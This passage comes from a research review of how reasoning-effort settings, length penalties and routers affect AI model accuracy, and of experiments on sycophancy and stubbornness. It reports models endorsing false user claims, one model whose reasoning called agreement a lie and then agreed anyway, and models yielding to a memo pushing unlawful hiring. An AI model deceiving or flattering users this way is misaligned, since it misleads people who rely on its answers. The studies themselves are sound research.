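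FutureSearch's *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same at minimal effort (0.504) as at low effort (0.499), but minimal effort cost twice as much and took longer, even though it is the lower setting. Perhaps an agent that thinks less before each search needs more searches.

*Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) quotes another FutureSearch article, which covers more than 150 research tasks. For three of four leading models, higher effort gave "equal or worse scores while costing significantly more". FutureSearch's explanation was that more deliberation doesn't help when the difficulty lies in finding the information. This is plausible, but it can't be true of all searches, because higher effort does help find information if it makes a model open a third search result where it would have stopped at the first.

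Saxton also ran two small tests on one mid-range model, with three runs at each of three effort levels. One test used a piece of code with eight planted faults, and the other used ten mathematics and counting problems. Every run got full marks, and the only difference he could find was that high effort took longer. He notes that these results are not evidence about long, hard tasks. They do show how a person could use an assistant for months on tasks of this size without discovering that its effort level had changed.

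Anthropic advises developers that they can set effort too high or too low. According to Martin, a model with too much effort keeps deliberating after it has run out of evidence, which wastes money and can make the answer worse. A model with too little effort stops before it has enough evidence and skips checks it would normally make.

The guide offers stronger evidence that too little effort harms answers than that too much does. Fable 5's programming results show how much a low setting can reduce performance. At high settings, the figures show wasted money but no drop in scores as effort rose. The closest example of harm involves instructions rather than the effort level. Martin's team gave Claude Opus 5.5 an old prompt that told it to reason in a written scratchpad, in addition to its built-in thinking. On three customer support requests, the model wrote a tool call inside its reasoning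 and never executed it.

As with Claude Code's medium default, too little effort is probably harder for users to detect than too much because, as Martin warns, "the answer looks finished" even when it rests on partial information.

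## Experiments on letting the system choose how long to reason

A company can save money on reasoning without making its answers worse only if something identifies the questions that need it. Models can learn to reason briefly or at length on request, or to choose for themselves. In tests from 2025 and 2026, however, both models and routers often misjudged which questions needed reasoning, and most of the lost accuracy was on hard questions.

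### How a model learns effort levels

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. In the basic recipe that Raschka describes, a program scores each final answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct 200-token solution gets the same score as a correct 20,000-token solution, so developers who want effort levels have to add something that makes length matter.

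Training can start with labeled examples. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer mathematics problems several times in a quick format and several times in a reasoning format, then trained it to imitate only the correct answers. This teaches the model to produce both kinds of answer, but not when to use each.

The next step is reinforcement learning with a length penalty. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, gives an unusually complete recipe. The developers put a line in the system prompt that requests an effort between 1 and 100. The model then answers each problem several times at each of a few effort values, and every answer gets a reward:

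reward = c − min(C, k(b) × ℓ / L), where k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b₀)/τ)

Here c is the score for the answer itself, for example 1 if it is correct. ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, and L is the reference length by which it is divided. b is the requested effort, and b₀ is the lowest effort used in training. k(b) sets how heavily reasoning is penalized. It equals k₀ at the lowest effort and falls as the requested effort rises, faster when τ is smaller. C is the largest penalty that one answer can receive.

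Suppose that 5,000 reasoning tokens give the model a 70% chance of solving a problem and 10,000 tokens give it 80%. Let L be 10,000, k₀ be 0.4, and b₀ and τ both be 25. At effort 25, the length penalty is 0.2 for the short attempt and 0.4 for the long one, so their expected rewards are 0.50 and 0.40, and training favors the short one. At effort 100, the penalty per 10,000 tokens falls to about 0.02, so the expected rewards are 0.69 and 0.78, and training favors the long one. Because the method compares answers only with others written at the same effort, the model learns to adjust its reasoning length to the requested effort.

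DeepSeek's customers see three labels, low, high and max, which stand for effort values of 50, 75 and 100. Like the numbers behind Claude Code's levels, these values are not percentages of a maximum length. Raising effort from 25 to 100 made the output about 2.5 times as long and raised the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%. Efforts of 60 to 80 gave most of the accuracy for less than half the tokens.

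*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of an effort number and a length penalty. Alibaba's Qwen3 instead enforces its thinking budgets by interrupting the reasoning, according to Sun, Kwon and colleagues in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). They point out that the published recipes don't guarantee that a higher effort level will do better than a lower one on a particular question.

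A badly designed length penalty can remove reasoning almost entirely. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model that writes search queries was penalized for length whether or not the result was good. Quality first rose to 72.8% while the typical reasoning shrank to 6 tokens. As training continued, the share of answers with any written reasoning fell from 72% to 0.2%, and quality dropped to 64.8%, slightly below where it had started. *Ares* (2026), which trains a separate model to set an agent's effort at each step, penalizes effort only when the agent succeeds. Otherwise, the model could learn to fail difficult tasks quickly and with little effort.

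### Learning whether to reason at all

A model can also learn to choose between answering immediately and reasoning first. *AdaptThink* (2025) trained two small models to make this choice, using only mathematics problems because their answers are easy to check.

Kim and colleagues reduced the choice to a single token. After the marker that opens the model's reasoning, one line break starts a long chain of reasoning, while two line breaks end the reasoning and go straight to the answer. For each training problem, they forced half of the attempts into each mode and counted the correct ones. They then trained only the model's choice of that first token, favoring a mode on problems where it succeeded more often than usual. This took about 2% of the computing that earlier methods needed.

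The developer can then set a threshold so that the model answers immediately only if it gives the quick option at least a certain probability. In a test on 500 mathematics problems with a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 62 problems immediately, and its overall accuracy was 83.8%, about the same as when it reasoned on every problem. With a threshold of 0.70, it answered 155 immediately, and accuracy fell to 82.2%. Lowering this hidden threshold by 0.05 therefore switched 93 problems from reasoning to quick answers.

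Methods that save tokens may solve fewer hard problems. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several on the 2024 AIME problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts was right. One earlier method cut the average response from about 14,200 tokens to 8,000, but the share of problems solved fell from 46% to 36%.

Their own method rewards short answers more strongly on problems that the original model usually solves. A model trained this way solved 56% of the test problems with about 10,200 tokens, while another model trained on the same problems without the method solved 58% with 8,500. Most of the improvement in accuracy may therefore have come from the training problems rather than from better allocation of reasoning. The method did save tokens on an easier test, where the model trained with it used about 1,050 per answer and the other model used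 1,360, with nearly equal accuracy.

### Deciding before the work or during it

A separate router has to choose how long the model will reason before work on the question begins. Its input includes the user's message but not, for example, the page of a lease that makes the question difficult. With adaptive thinking, the model can start on the problem, then continue if it finds a contradiction or stop if it finds the answer early. In longer tasks, it can also think again after each search it runs or file it reads.

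Evidence on routers suggests that deciding early lowers accuracy. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five collections of questions. The best method in each collection was 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than a perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. The methods had very different designs, yet the top five differed by only 0.22 points on average.

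In one collection, the 14% of questions that few models could answer accounted for about 65% of the gap. More training data, larger components and further training improved eight of the routers by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues concluded that routers had mostly learned which models are good in general, and suggested giving them part of an attempted answer before they choose a model.

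Models are not much better at predicting how much effort a task needs. Sun and colleagues asked models to choose an effort level from a task's description and found no consistent advantage over choosing at random.

It worked better to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest if a check showed that the first attempt had failed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 88.6% with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort tested, and the cost was 17.4% lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the retry method gets two attempts and needs only one to succeed. The method also needs a reliable check, such as the tests programmers can often run, and the office manager with the lease has no comparable way to check an answer.

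Letting a model change how deeply it reasons during a task also shows promise. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) trained a small model to choose among four depths at each step of simulated household tasks. It completed 92.5% of them using about 1,740 tokens, while a version that always reasoned at the greatest depth completed 86.5% using 4,640. The simulated environments are simple and repetitive, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary conversations.

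Commercial adaptive thinking has clear limits. Sun and colleagues looked at Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at every effort setting they tried. Raising the effort from low to xhigh tripled the cost of these tasks, although low was enough. If the model had matched its work closely to each task, the cost should have risen much less.

Sonnet 5 scored lower at low effort, where it may skip reasoning, than with thinking switched off. Its score was 72.3% compared with 79.7% on competition mathematics, and 78.8% compared with 81.8% on graduate-level science. The mathematics difference is uncertain because there were only 30 problems. Perhaps the model writes more of its working in the visible answer when it cannot think beforehand.

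A model that can revise its decision may also fail to stop when it is making no progress. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared people and models on visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, whereas the models wrote longer reasoning when they failed.

Difficulty also does not measure how much an error would matter. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, did only about 20% more thinking on high-consequence programming tasks than on low-consequence ones. A model using adaptive thinking may therefore think no more about a question on a costly lease than about one on a football score.

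### Measuring too much and too little together

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines easy and hard questions, because a test with only one kind would reward a model for either never reasoning or always reasoning. The easy part has 1,460 questions, such as how many centimeters there are in a one-meter rod. For most of these, the researchers kept a question only if another model answered it correctly eight times out of eight. The hard part has 550 puzzles and 60 competition problems. The researchers kept only types of puzzle on which a small reasoning model clearly beat a much larger model without reasoning.

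On the easy part, a correct answer earns full credit if the model used no thinking tokens, half credit if it used 500, and nothing if it used 1,000 or more. On the hard part, only correctness counts. With E as the easy score and H as the hard score, the combined score is

2 × E × H / (E + H)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 33 models, with 71.1 out of 100.

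The researchers also gave Qwen3 models a router that chose between reasoning and a direct answer:

| Qwen3 models, averaged | Easy questions right | Thinking tokens per easy question | Hard questions right | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reasoning | 97.0% | 1,544 | 45.9% | 24.3 |
| Never reasoning | 94.5% | 0 | 13.7% | 23.7 |
| Trained router | 95.9% | 876 | 41.7% | 46.9 |
| Perfect router | 94.5% | 0 | 45.9% | 61.2 |

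The router nearly doubled the combined score. However, the token counts suggest that it sent more than half of the easy questions to reasoning, and the hard scores suggest that it failed to send roughly one hard question in eight. These models date from 2025. A router in a product has a more difficult job, because real messages do not divide so neatly into easy and hard.

More recent evidence on commercial routers is less favorable. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions, including mathematics, coding and office work. They did not test ChatGPT's own router. They compared the routers with a random choice between two well-chosen models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that gave the same average cost. No router beat the random choice, and the worst was 10.5 points less accurate. The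 routers' choices were at most weakly related to the questions' difficulty.

Wang and colleagues, who work at the AI company Fastino Labs, reported that the router they designed did not beat random choice either, though they might be expected to favor it. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) likewise found that widely used commercial routers failed to reliably beat a simple baseline.

Part of the explanation is the goal developers set for routers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, when a router could send only a fifth of all questions to a stronger model, sending the next-hardest fifth gave 6.3 points more accuracy than sending the hardest fifth, because both models often failed on the hardest questions. A router optimized for the best average accuracy at a given cost may therefore learn to leave the hardest questions with the cheaper model. That is reasonable for the company's average, but a person with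 a very hard question gets the weaker model when a careful attempt would matter most.

### An average that hides the misses

An invented example shows how a router can look good and still fail often on hard questions. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy, and the assistant gets 95% of them right with or without reasoning. It gets 40% of the remaining hard questions right in fast mode and 80% with reasoning. The router sends every easy question to fast mode and 70% of the hard ones to reasoning.

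| Arrangement | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Router | 95% | 68% | 89.6% |
| Always reasoning | 95% | 80% | 92% |

The router scores within 2.4 points of always reasoning and skips reasoning on 86% of questions. But out of every 1,000 questions, it sends 60 hard ones to fast mode, and the assistant gets 36 of those wrong. Those 60 questions are 6% of the total but account for about 35% of the assistant's 104 mistakes.

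An assistant may have a 40% chance of answering a hard question correctly without reasoning and an 80% chance with it. If a user asks the question twice, and small differences in wording or context make the router decide afresh each time, the two attempts get different modes 42% of the time. In about 44% of all pairs, one answer will be right and the other wrong. This would still happen in 32% of pairs if the assistant always reasoned, so a contradiction is poor evidence that the mode changed.

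Counting correct routing decisions can be even more misleading. With these proportions, a router that sends everything to fast mode makes the right choice for 80% of questions without detecting a single hard one. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a small model was the right choice for 79.3% of the questions, and the trained router learned to pick it almost every time. It sent 621 questions that needed a larger model to the small one, and sent only one to a larger model unnecessarily. A router trained on randomly shuffled labels had the same accuracy of 79.3%. When the original router did distinguish between questions, it relied mainly on their length.

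### Whether rewording changes the amount

Some changes in wording have a large effect on routing. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) added mathematical or coding keywords to requests, such as writing and role-play, that routers normally sent to a weaker model. On average, this changed the routing decision for 98% of the requests.

Accidental changes seem to matter less, at least on average. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) reports that corrupting 30% of the characters in a question lowered routing accuracy by only about 1 to 1.4 points. Harmful and helpful switches between models can cancel out in that average, so a user asking one question may still be affected by a switch.

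Wording also affects how long a model reasons once it has started. Aggarwal and colleagues found that telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their thinking on easy questions by 23% with no loss of accuracy, while asking them to think step by step increased it by about 10%. Models also thought longer when the answer was a number, even if that number was a simple fact. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. The office manager might therefore get more reasoning by asking how much the firm would owe if it left in March than by asking whether it could leave, although both answers depend on the same two clauses.

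The amount of reasoning can change even if the user repeats a question word for word. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) changed the first word of a model's reasoning from "Okay" or "Alright" to "First". In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the rest of the reasoning became 13% to 24% shorter, and accuracy fell by up to 2.7 points. So if a model happens to start its reasoning differently on two identical requests at the same effort level, the reasoning can also differ in length.

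## Experiments on sycophancy and stubbornness

The amount of reasoning also affects whether an assistant gives way when a user disagrees with it. If the model can check the disputed answer, more reasoning usually makes it less likely to give way to a user who is wrong. The effects are mixed when the disagreement is about a personal decision or when the model is under pressure from an institution. Few of the experiments include users who are right, so a model that gives way less often could be judging objections better or could merely be harder to correct.

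### Fast and reasoning versions compared

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports sycophancy results for both models that ChatGPT's router chose between. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. The reasoning model did better than both. The router may therefore have made the assistant slightly less sycophantic when it moved a conversation from the fast model to the reasoning model.

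Reasoning doesn't explain most of the improvement, though. GPT-4o and the fast GPT-5 model both answered without long reasoning, and the sycophancy score still fell by almost two-thirds from the first to the second. Training is the more likely cause, since OpenAI graded responses for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward. Mowshowitz worried that penalizing obvious flattery might teach a model to flatter more subtly, and a similar grade could then miss the subtler flattery.

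xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) compares two configurations of one model. In the test, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4.1 followed the suggestion 19% of the time when it reasoned first and 23% of the time when it answered directly. The older Grok 4 did so only 7% of the time. Someone who upgraded from Grok 4 would have met a much bigger change than someone who turned reasoning on or off.

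xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) divides its scores by single-agent and multi-agent mode, not by effort level. The multi-agent mode changed its answer to match a wrong suggestion slightly less often, 3% of the time against 4%. But on a second test, which compares the replies given to users with opposite beliefs, it did slightly worse, at 38% against 35%. xAI gives no margins of error, and differences this small may be chance.

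The reasoning version of a model can also be more sycophantic than the non-reasoning version. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a stubborn and mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. They tested several models, including Olmo 3 Instruct and its reasoning counterpart, Olmo 3 Think, which are open models of the same size. On 100 questions with a false premise, Instruct ended up endorsing the premise in 90% of conversations and Think in 88%. Each had failed to state the correct position at the outset in 37 conversations, so the user's pressure accounted for 53 of Instruct's failures and 51 of Think's. On 100 questions built on a stereotype, Think gave way in 62% of conversations and Instruct in 44%.

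The GPT-5 and Olmo results compare models that were trained differently, so they help predict what happens when a product switches models but can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### One model with and without reasoning

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models about 3,000 questions with a correct answer and about 3,000 matters of judgment, such as everyday moral dilemmas. They asked each question neutrally, then added a suggestion either from the user ("I think the answer might be...") or attributed to a Stanford professor. On the questions with a correct answer, the suggestion was always wrong and always differed from the model's neutral answer. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

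The table gives the share of cases in which a model that had answered correctly switched to the suggested answer:

| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
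| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models, sometimes by a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more sycophantic, also on questions it had originally answered incorrectly, where its rate of following the user rose from 25% to 45%. Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy. That is fair as an average, but it would have misled anyone using Claude at the time. All six models are old, and asking a model to write out its steps differs from raising its effort level. o3-mini also reasons privately before every answer, so even its "direct" answers involved reasoning.

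*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi et al., 2026) provides better evidence on recent models. The researchers tested eight models with reasoning switched off, then retested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning. The model first answered a question, and the user then pushed a particular answer or opinion three times. The researchers collected 103,939 replies across 200 questions and 13 styles of pressure.

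The results depended mainly on how hard the user's claim was to check. With reasoning off, the eight models ended up endorsing a false claim about a well-established fact in only 1.3% of conversations. To vary difficulty without changing much else, the researchers used logic puzzles with a fixed list of clues and calculated how many clues it takes to rule out the wrong answer the user was pushing. For example, if a single clue contradicts the claim that the Dane owns the dog, a model can reject that claim by quoting the clue. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations where one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% where refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

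Many of these concessions came when models had no good answer of their own. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not reliably solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. An ordinary sycophancy score counts both cases as yielding, but a model that can't solve the puzzle needs more reasoning or ability, while a model that abandons a solution it can reach may need different training.

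With maximum reasoning, the share of conversations on the harder puzzles in which the model adopted the user's wrong answer fell to zero, from 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The share of puzzles Luna solved at the first attempt rose from 24.4% to 98.1%. This supports the explanation that the model stops following the user because it can now work out the answer.

The figure for Claude somewhat overstates the effect. At maximum reasoning, Claude exceeded its limit of 64,000 tokens on 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations, and gave no gradable answer. On the conversations completed at both settings, the drop was 7.8 points. The researchers compared only the two extremes, so the results don't show how much of the benefit a medium setting would provide.

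On personal decisions, by contrast, the eight models endorsed the choice the user was pushing in 77.0% of conversations. With maximum reasoning, Claude's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while Luna's hardly changed, from 91.0% to 89.6%. At either setting, Luna will probably encourage someone who asks whether to quit a job and makes clear that they want to.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real conversations (quoted in Willison, 2026). An automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic did not break these figures down by effort level.

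The choice of model also matters more when there is no answer to check. With reasoning off, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side of a contested policy question in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%. If a product switches models during a political conversation, for example because of a usage limit, the assistant may suddenly become much more or much less willing to agree with the user.

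More thinking can make a model more likely to give in to pressure. *HireWatch* (2026) tests whether models respect US employment law under pressure from the prompt. When the pressure came from a policy memo, moving from the baseline to low thinking effort raised the measured failure rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average failure rate rose from 14.5% with thinking off to 17.3% at low effort and 22.8% at high effort. However, the first increase was well within what chance could produce, and many individual trials did not change. When the prompt included only the job context and no memo, the failure rate stayed low at every setting.

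A memo differs from an objection because an assistant is normally supposed to follow its operator's policies. Perhaps a model that thinks longer takes more account of everything in the prompt, including the memo, much as Claude Opus 4 was more distracted by irrelevant passages when it reasoned longer about counting fruit.

### Yielding hidden in the reasoning

Longer reasoning also gives a model more room to justify an answer it should have rejected. Feng and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three open models when the models followed the suggestion. On questions with a correct answer, the reasoning was most often inconsistent. It supported a different answer, or none, before the conclusion switched to the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggestion. On matters of judgment, it usually listed the advantages of the suggested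 option and left out the drawbacks.

The reasoning barely differed from that of unbiased answers in length, vocabulary, sentence structure or tone. A user who reads to the end can easily catch a sudden switch there, but a one-sided argument is much harder to catch because everything in it can be true. When the answer did not follow the suggestion, the reasoning was not very informative either, because it usually didn't mention the suggestion.

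Feng and colleagues also measured which answer the model's internal state favored at regular points during its reasoning. In some responses, the internal state shifted toward the suggested answer, while in others it favored that answer at first and then shifted away. Stopping the reasoning early could therefore prevent the model from correcting itself in some cases and from becoming sycophantic in others.

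Sometimes a model reasons correctly but still agrees with the user's mistake in its reply. In *SPINE*, Tang and colleagues found that, among models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analyzed. In one conversation, the simulated user kept insisting that stoplights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. Its reasoning on that turn identified agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) describes leading models that worked out the right value in a mathematics problem, recognized that the user's hint was wrong, and then gave the hint as their answer.

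Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested five reasoning models on questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly without pressure. When a user then asserted a wrong answer, models that switched to it nearly always did so in both their reasoning and their final answer. On average, the rates of switching in the two differed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

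The disagreement may come mostly from different definitions. Islam and colleagues had AI judges mark reasoning as sycophantic if it showed signs of giving in to the user. If a model states the truth in its reasoning but then decides to agree with the user anyway, they could count that as sycophantic, while Tang and colleagues could count it as retaining the correct position. The tests also differ. A couple of turns about an image may make a model doubt what it saw, while 25 turns of argument may gradually lead a model to concede in its reply without changing its underlying answer.

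Islam and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning caused the wrong answers. For three models, they took cases in which every kind of pressure had succeeded, replaced the reasoning with the model's own earlier, correct version, and left the user's pressure in place. This corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers on mathematics problems, but only 31.4% on pathology slides. Good reasoning protects an answer much better when the model derives the answer from it step by step than when the answer depends on judging what an image shows.

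Islam and colleagues found only weak correlations between reasoning length and yielding to objections, and their direction differed from model to model. They did not vary any model's reasoning effort, so differences in question difficulty may have distorted the comparison. Their result suggests that a long pause is not a reliable sign that the assistant has stood up to an objection, but it doesn't contradict the large effect that Yang and colleagues produced by changing the effort setting.

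### How long users push

Researchers disagree about whether continued pressure makes models more likely to give way. Yang and colleagues found that 84% of final concessions first appeared right after the first push, and that emotional appeals and fallacious arguments worked slightly less well than plain repetition. Tang and colleagues found that failures kept accumulating, with GPT-5.6 Terra giving way on 25% of the false premises within 5 turns and 65% within 25. They also found that emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with a weakening position.

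The simulated user in *SPINE* wrote each message in response to the model's last reply, which probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues wrote all their messages in advance and stopped after three pushes. When Tang and colleagues used prewritten messages, models also collapsed much less often. Real users who keep arguing also adapt to the replies, so the higher figures are probably more realistic for long disputes, though few people would argue about a topic like stoplights for 25 turns.

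### Whether stronger models yield more

In January 2026, Chang reported that stronger models followed wrong hints more often than GPT-3.5 did on hard problems. The hint read as if the user had already calculated the answer. On the 100 longest problems of a school mathematics test, GPT-3.5 never gave the hinted answer, while leading models gave it 8% of the time. On 500 easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave it 24% of the time. In Chang's view, a model needs some ability to build a plausible path from the problem to a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5 lacked it on the hard problems.

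There is little evidence for this idea. The 8% figure represents eight of 100 problems. GPT-3.5 solved only 43% of the hard set, so it may have calculated its own wrong answers and made little use of the hint. The models also differ in age, size and training, any of which could affect how they respond to a hint.

Other results suggest that Chang's account is wrong as a general rule about hard problems. In Yang and colleagues' puzzles, models conceded about ten times as often when they could not solve the problem as when they could. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 itself, and in three of four comparisons it followed wrong suggestions more often on questions it had originally answered incorrectly. In the fourth, with a professor's suggestion and written reasoning, it yielded on 44% of the questions it had got right and 36% of those it had got wrong. Chang's account might hold in some situations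 like that one.

More capable models are not reliably better at resisting pressure. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong answers, with three kinds of justification, to the questions it put to models. A model's resistance to these answers was only weakly related to its performance without them. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers but became highly vulnerable when another model had written the justification. The most harmful kind of justification cut average performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two.

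The newest models do well on at least one such test. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presents correct work on a problem about forces in a structure and insists that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the work in 96.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5%. To separate sycophancy from inability, the researchers also did an analysis limited to problems that a model had already solved on its own. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution on 1.6% of these, compared with 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

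A model could get a perfect score on this task by confirming whatever work it receives. The high scores are evidence against sycophancy only if the same models also notice when a student's work is wrong.

### When the user is right

A model can be stubborn before anyone objects to its answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang et al., 2025) describes reasoning models that override a condition stated in a problem and solve a more familiar version instead, much as o3 did with the altered birthday puzzle. *When Thinking Fails* (Li et al., 2025) reports that reasoning first often made models worse at following simple instructions, such as how to format an answer. Claude Code users saw instructions missed at low effort, so a user whose instruction is missed can't tell from this whether the assistant reasoned too little or too much.

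Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested a bare challenge that could be right or wrong. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models had their thinking mode off but could reason in the visible reply. Lee varied the maximum length of that reply while keeping the questions and almost all of the first answers the same. The table gives three pairs of results:

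| Model and questions | Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
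| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

With the longer reply, Qwen3-4B became much better at finding its own mistakes on both general knowledge and school science. It also abandoned right answers more often on general knowledge and about as often on school science, so a test that counted only abandoned right answers would not have shown the improvement.

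Whether the challenge helps overall depends on how often the first answer was right. If a is the share of right first answers, k the share of those that the model abandons and c the share of wrong ones that it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The change is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B on general knowledge with the longer reply, the break-even point is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or about 76%. The model started at 66%, so being challenged helped.

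Under this rule, challenging a more accurate assistant can introduce more errors than it corrects. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, abandons only 5% of its right answers when challenged and corrects half of its wrong ones. If a user challenges 1,000 answers at random, about 48 right answers turn wrong and only 25 wrong ones turn right. But users don't challenge at random. If they object mainly when an answer looks wrong, fewer than 95% of the challenged answers are right, and challenging may well be worthwhile.

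Lee also showed that a low yielding rate can mislead. When he made OLMo-2 7B state its final answer immediately after the challenge, it never changed an answer, which would look like perfect firmness in a sycophancy test, but it also never corrected a mistake. When he adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to make it hold its position, the rate of abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate of corrected wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

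Training can have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how four small open models responded to pressure without evidence after a right answer, and to real evidence after a wrong one. They then trained the models to resist the pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 points less often after this training, but it also accepted evidence about 50 points less often. On a set of mathematics questions, training it only to accept evidence raised acceptance by 15 points but also made it give in to pressure 12 points more often. Training for both goals reduced the conflict but did not remove it in any of the four models.

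The models also responded differently to the same evidence depending on its apparent source. Llama 3.1 corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when the evidence came as a reference note and 53.9% when it came as the user's opinion. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 53.7% and 40.0%. If larger assistants behave the same way, the office manager with the lease would do better to quote the condition on page 31 than to paraphrase it as an opinion.

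Current commercial models can be stubborn too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compares how often models adopt a claim from the user and the same claim from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. On half of the questions the claim contradicted a correct answer from the model, and on the other half it corrected a wrong one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus look far less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted the trustworthy source's claim only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

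These averages imply that both models made many mistakes. Opus must have rejected at least 46% of the right claims from a trustworthy source, and Sonnet must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues would not count all of Sonnet's acceptances as failures, because a reliable source can be wrong and they judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time. But Opus also did poorly by that standard, since it gave a trustworthy source hardly more weight than a user with no evidence. Its 90.5% in the structures test may therefore be partly due to a general reluctance to change its answers.

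Shapira and colleagues also questioned whether models give in to users in order to please them. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. This result fits badly with the view of Tang and colleagues that a model in *SPINE* chooses to please the user, although a private multiple-choice answer and a long argument may involve different processes.

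### Telling judgment from stubbornness

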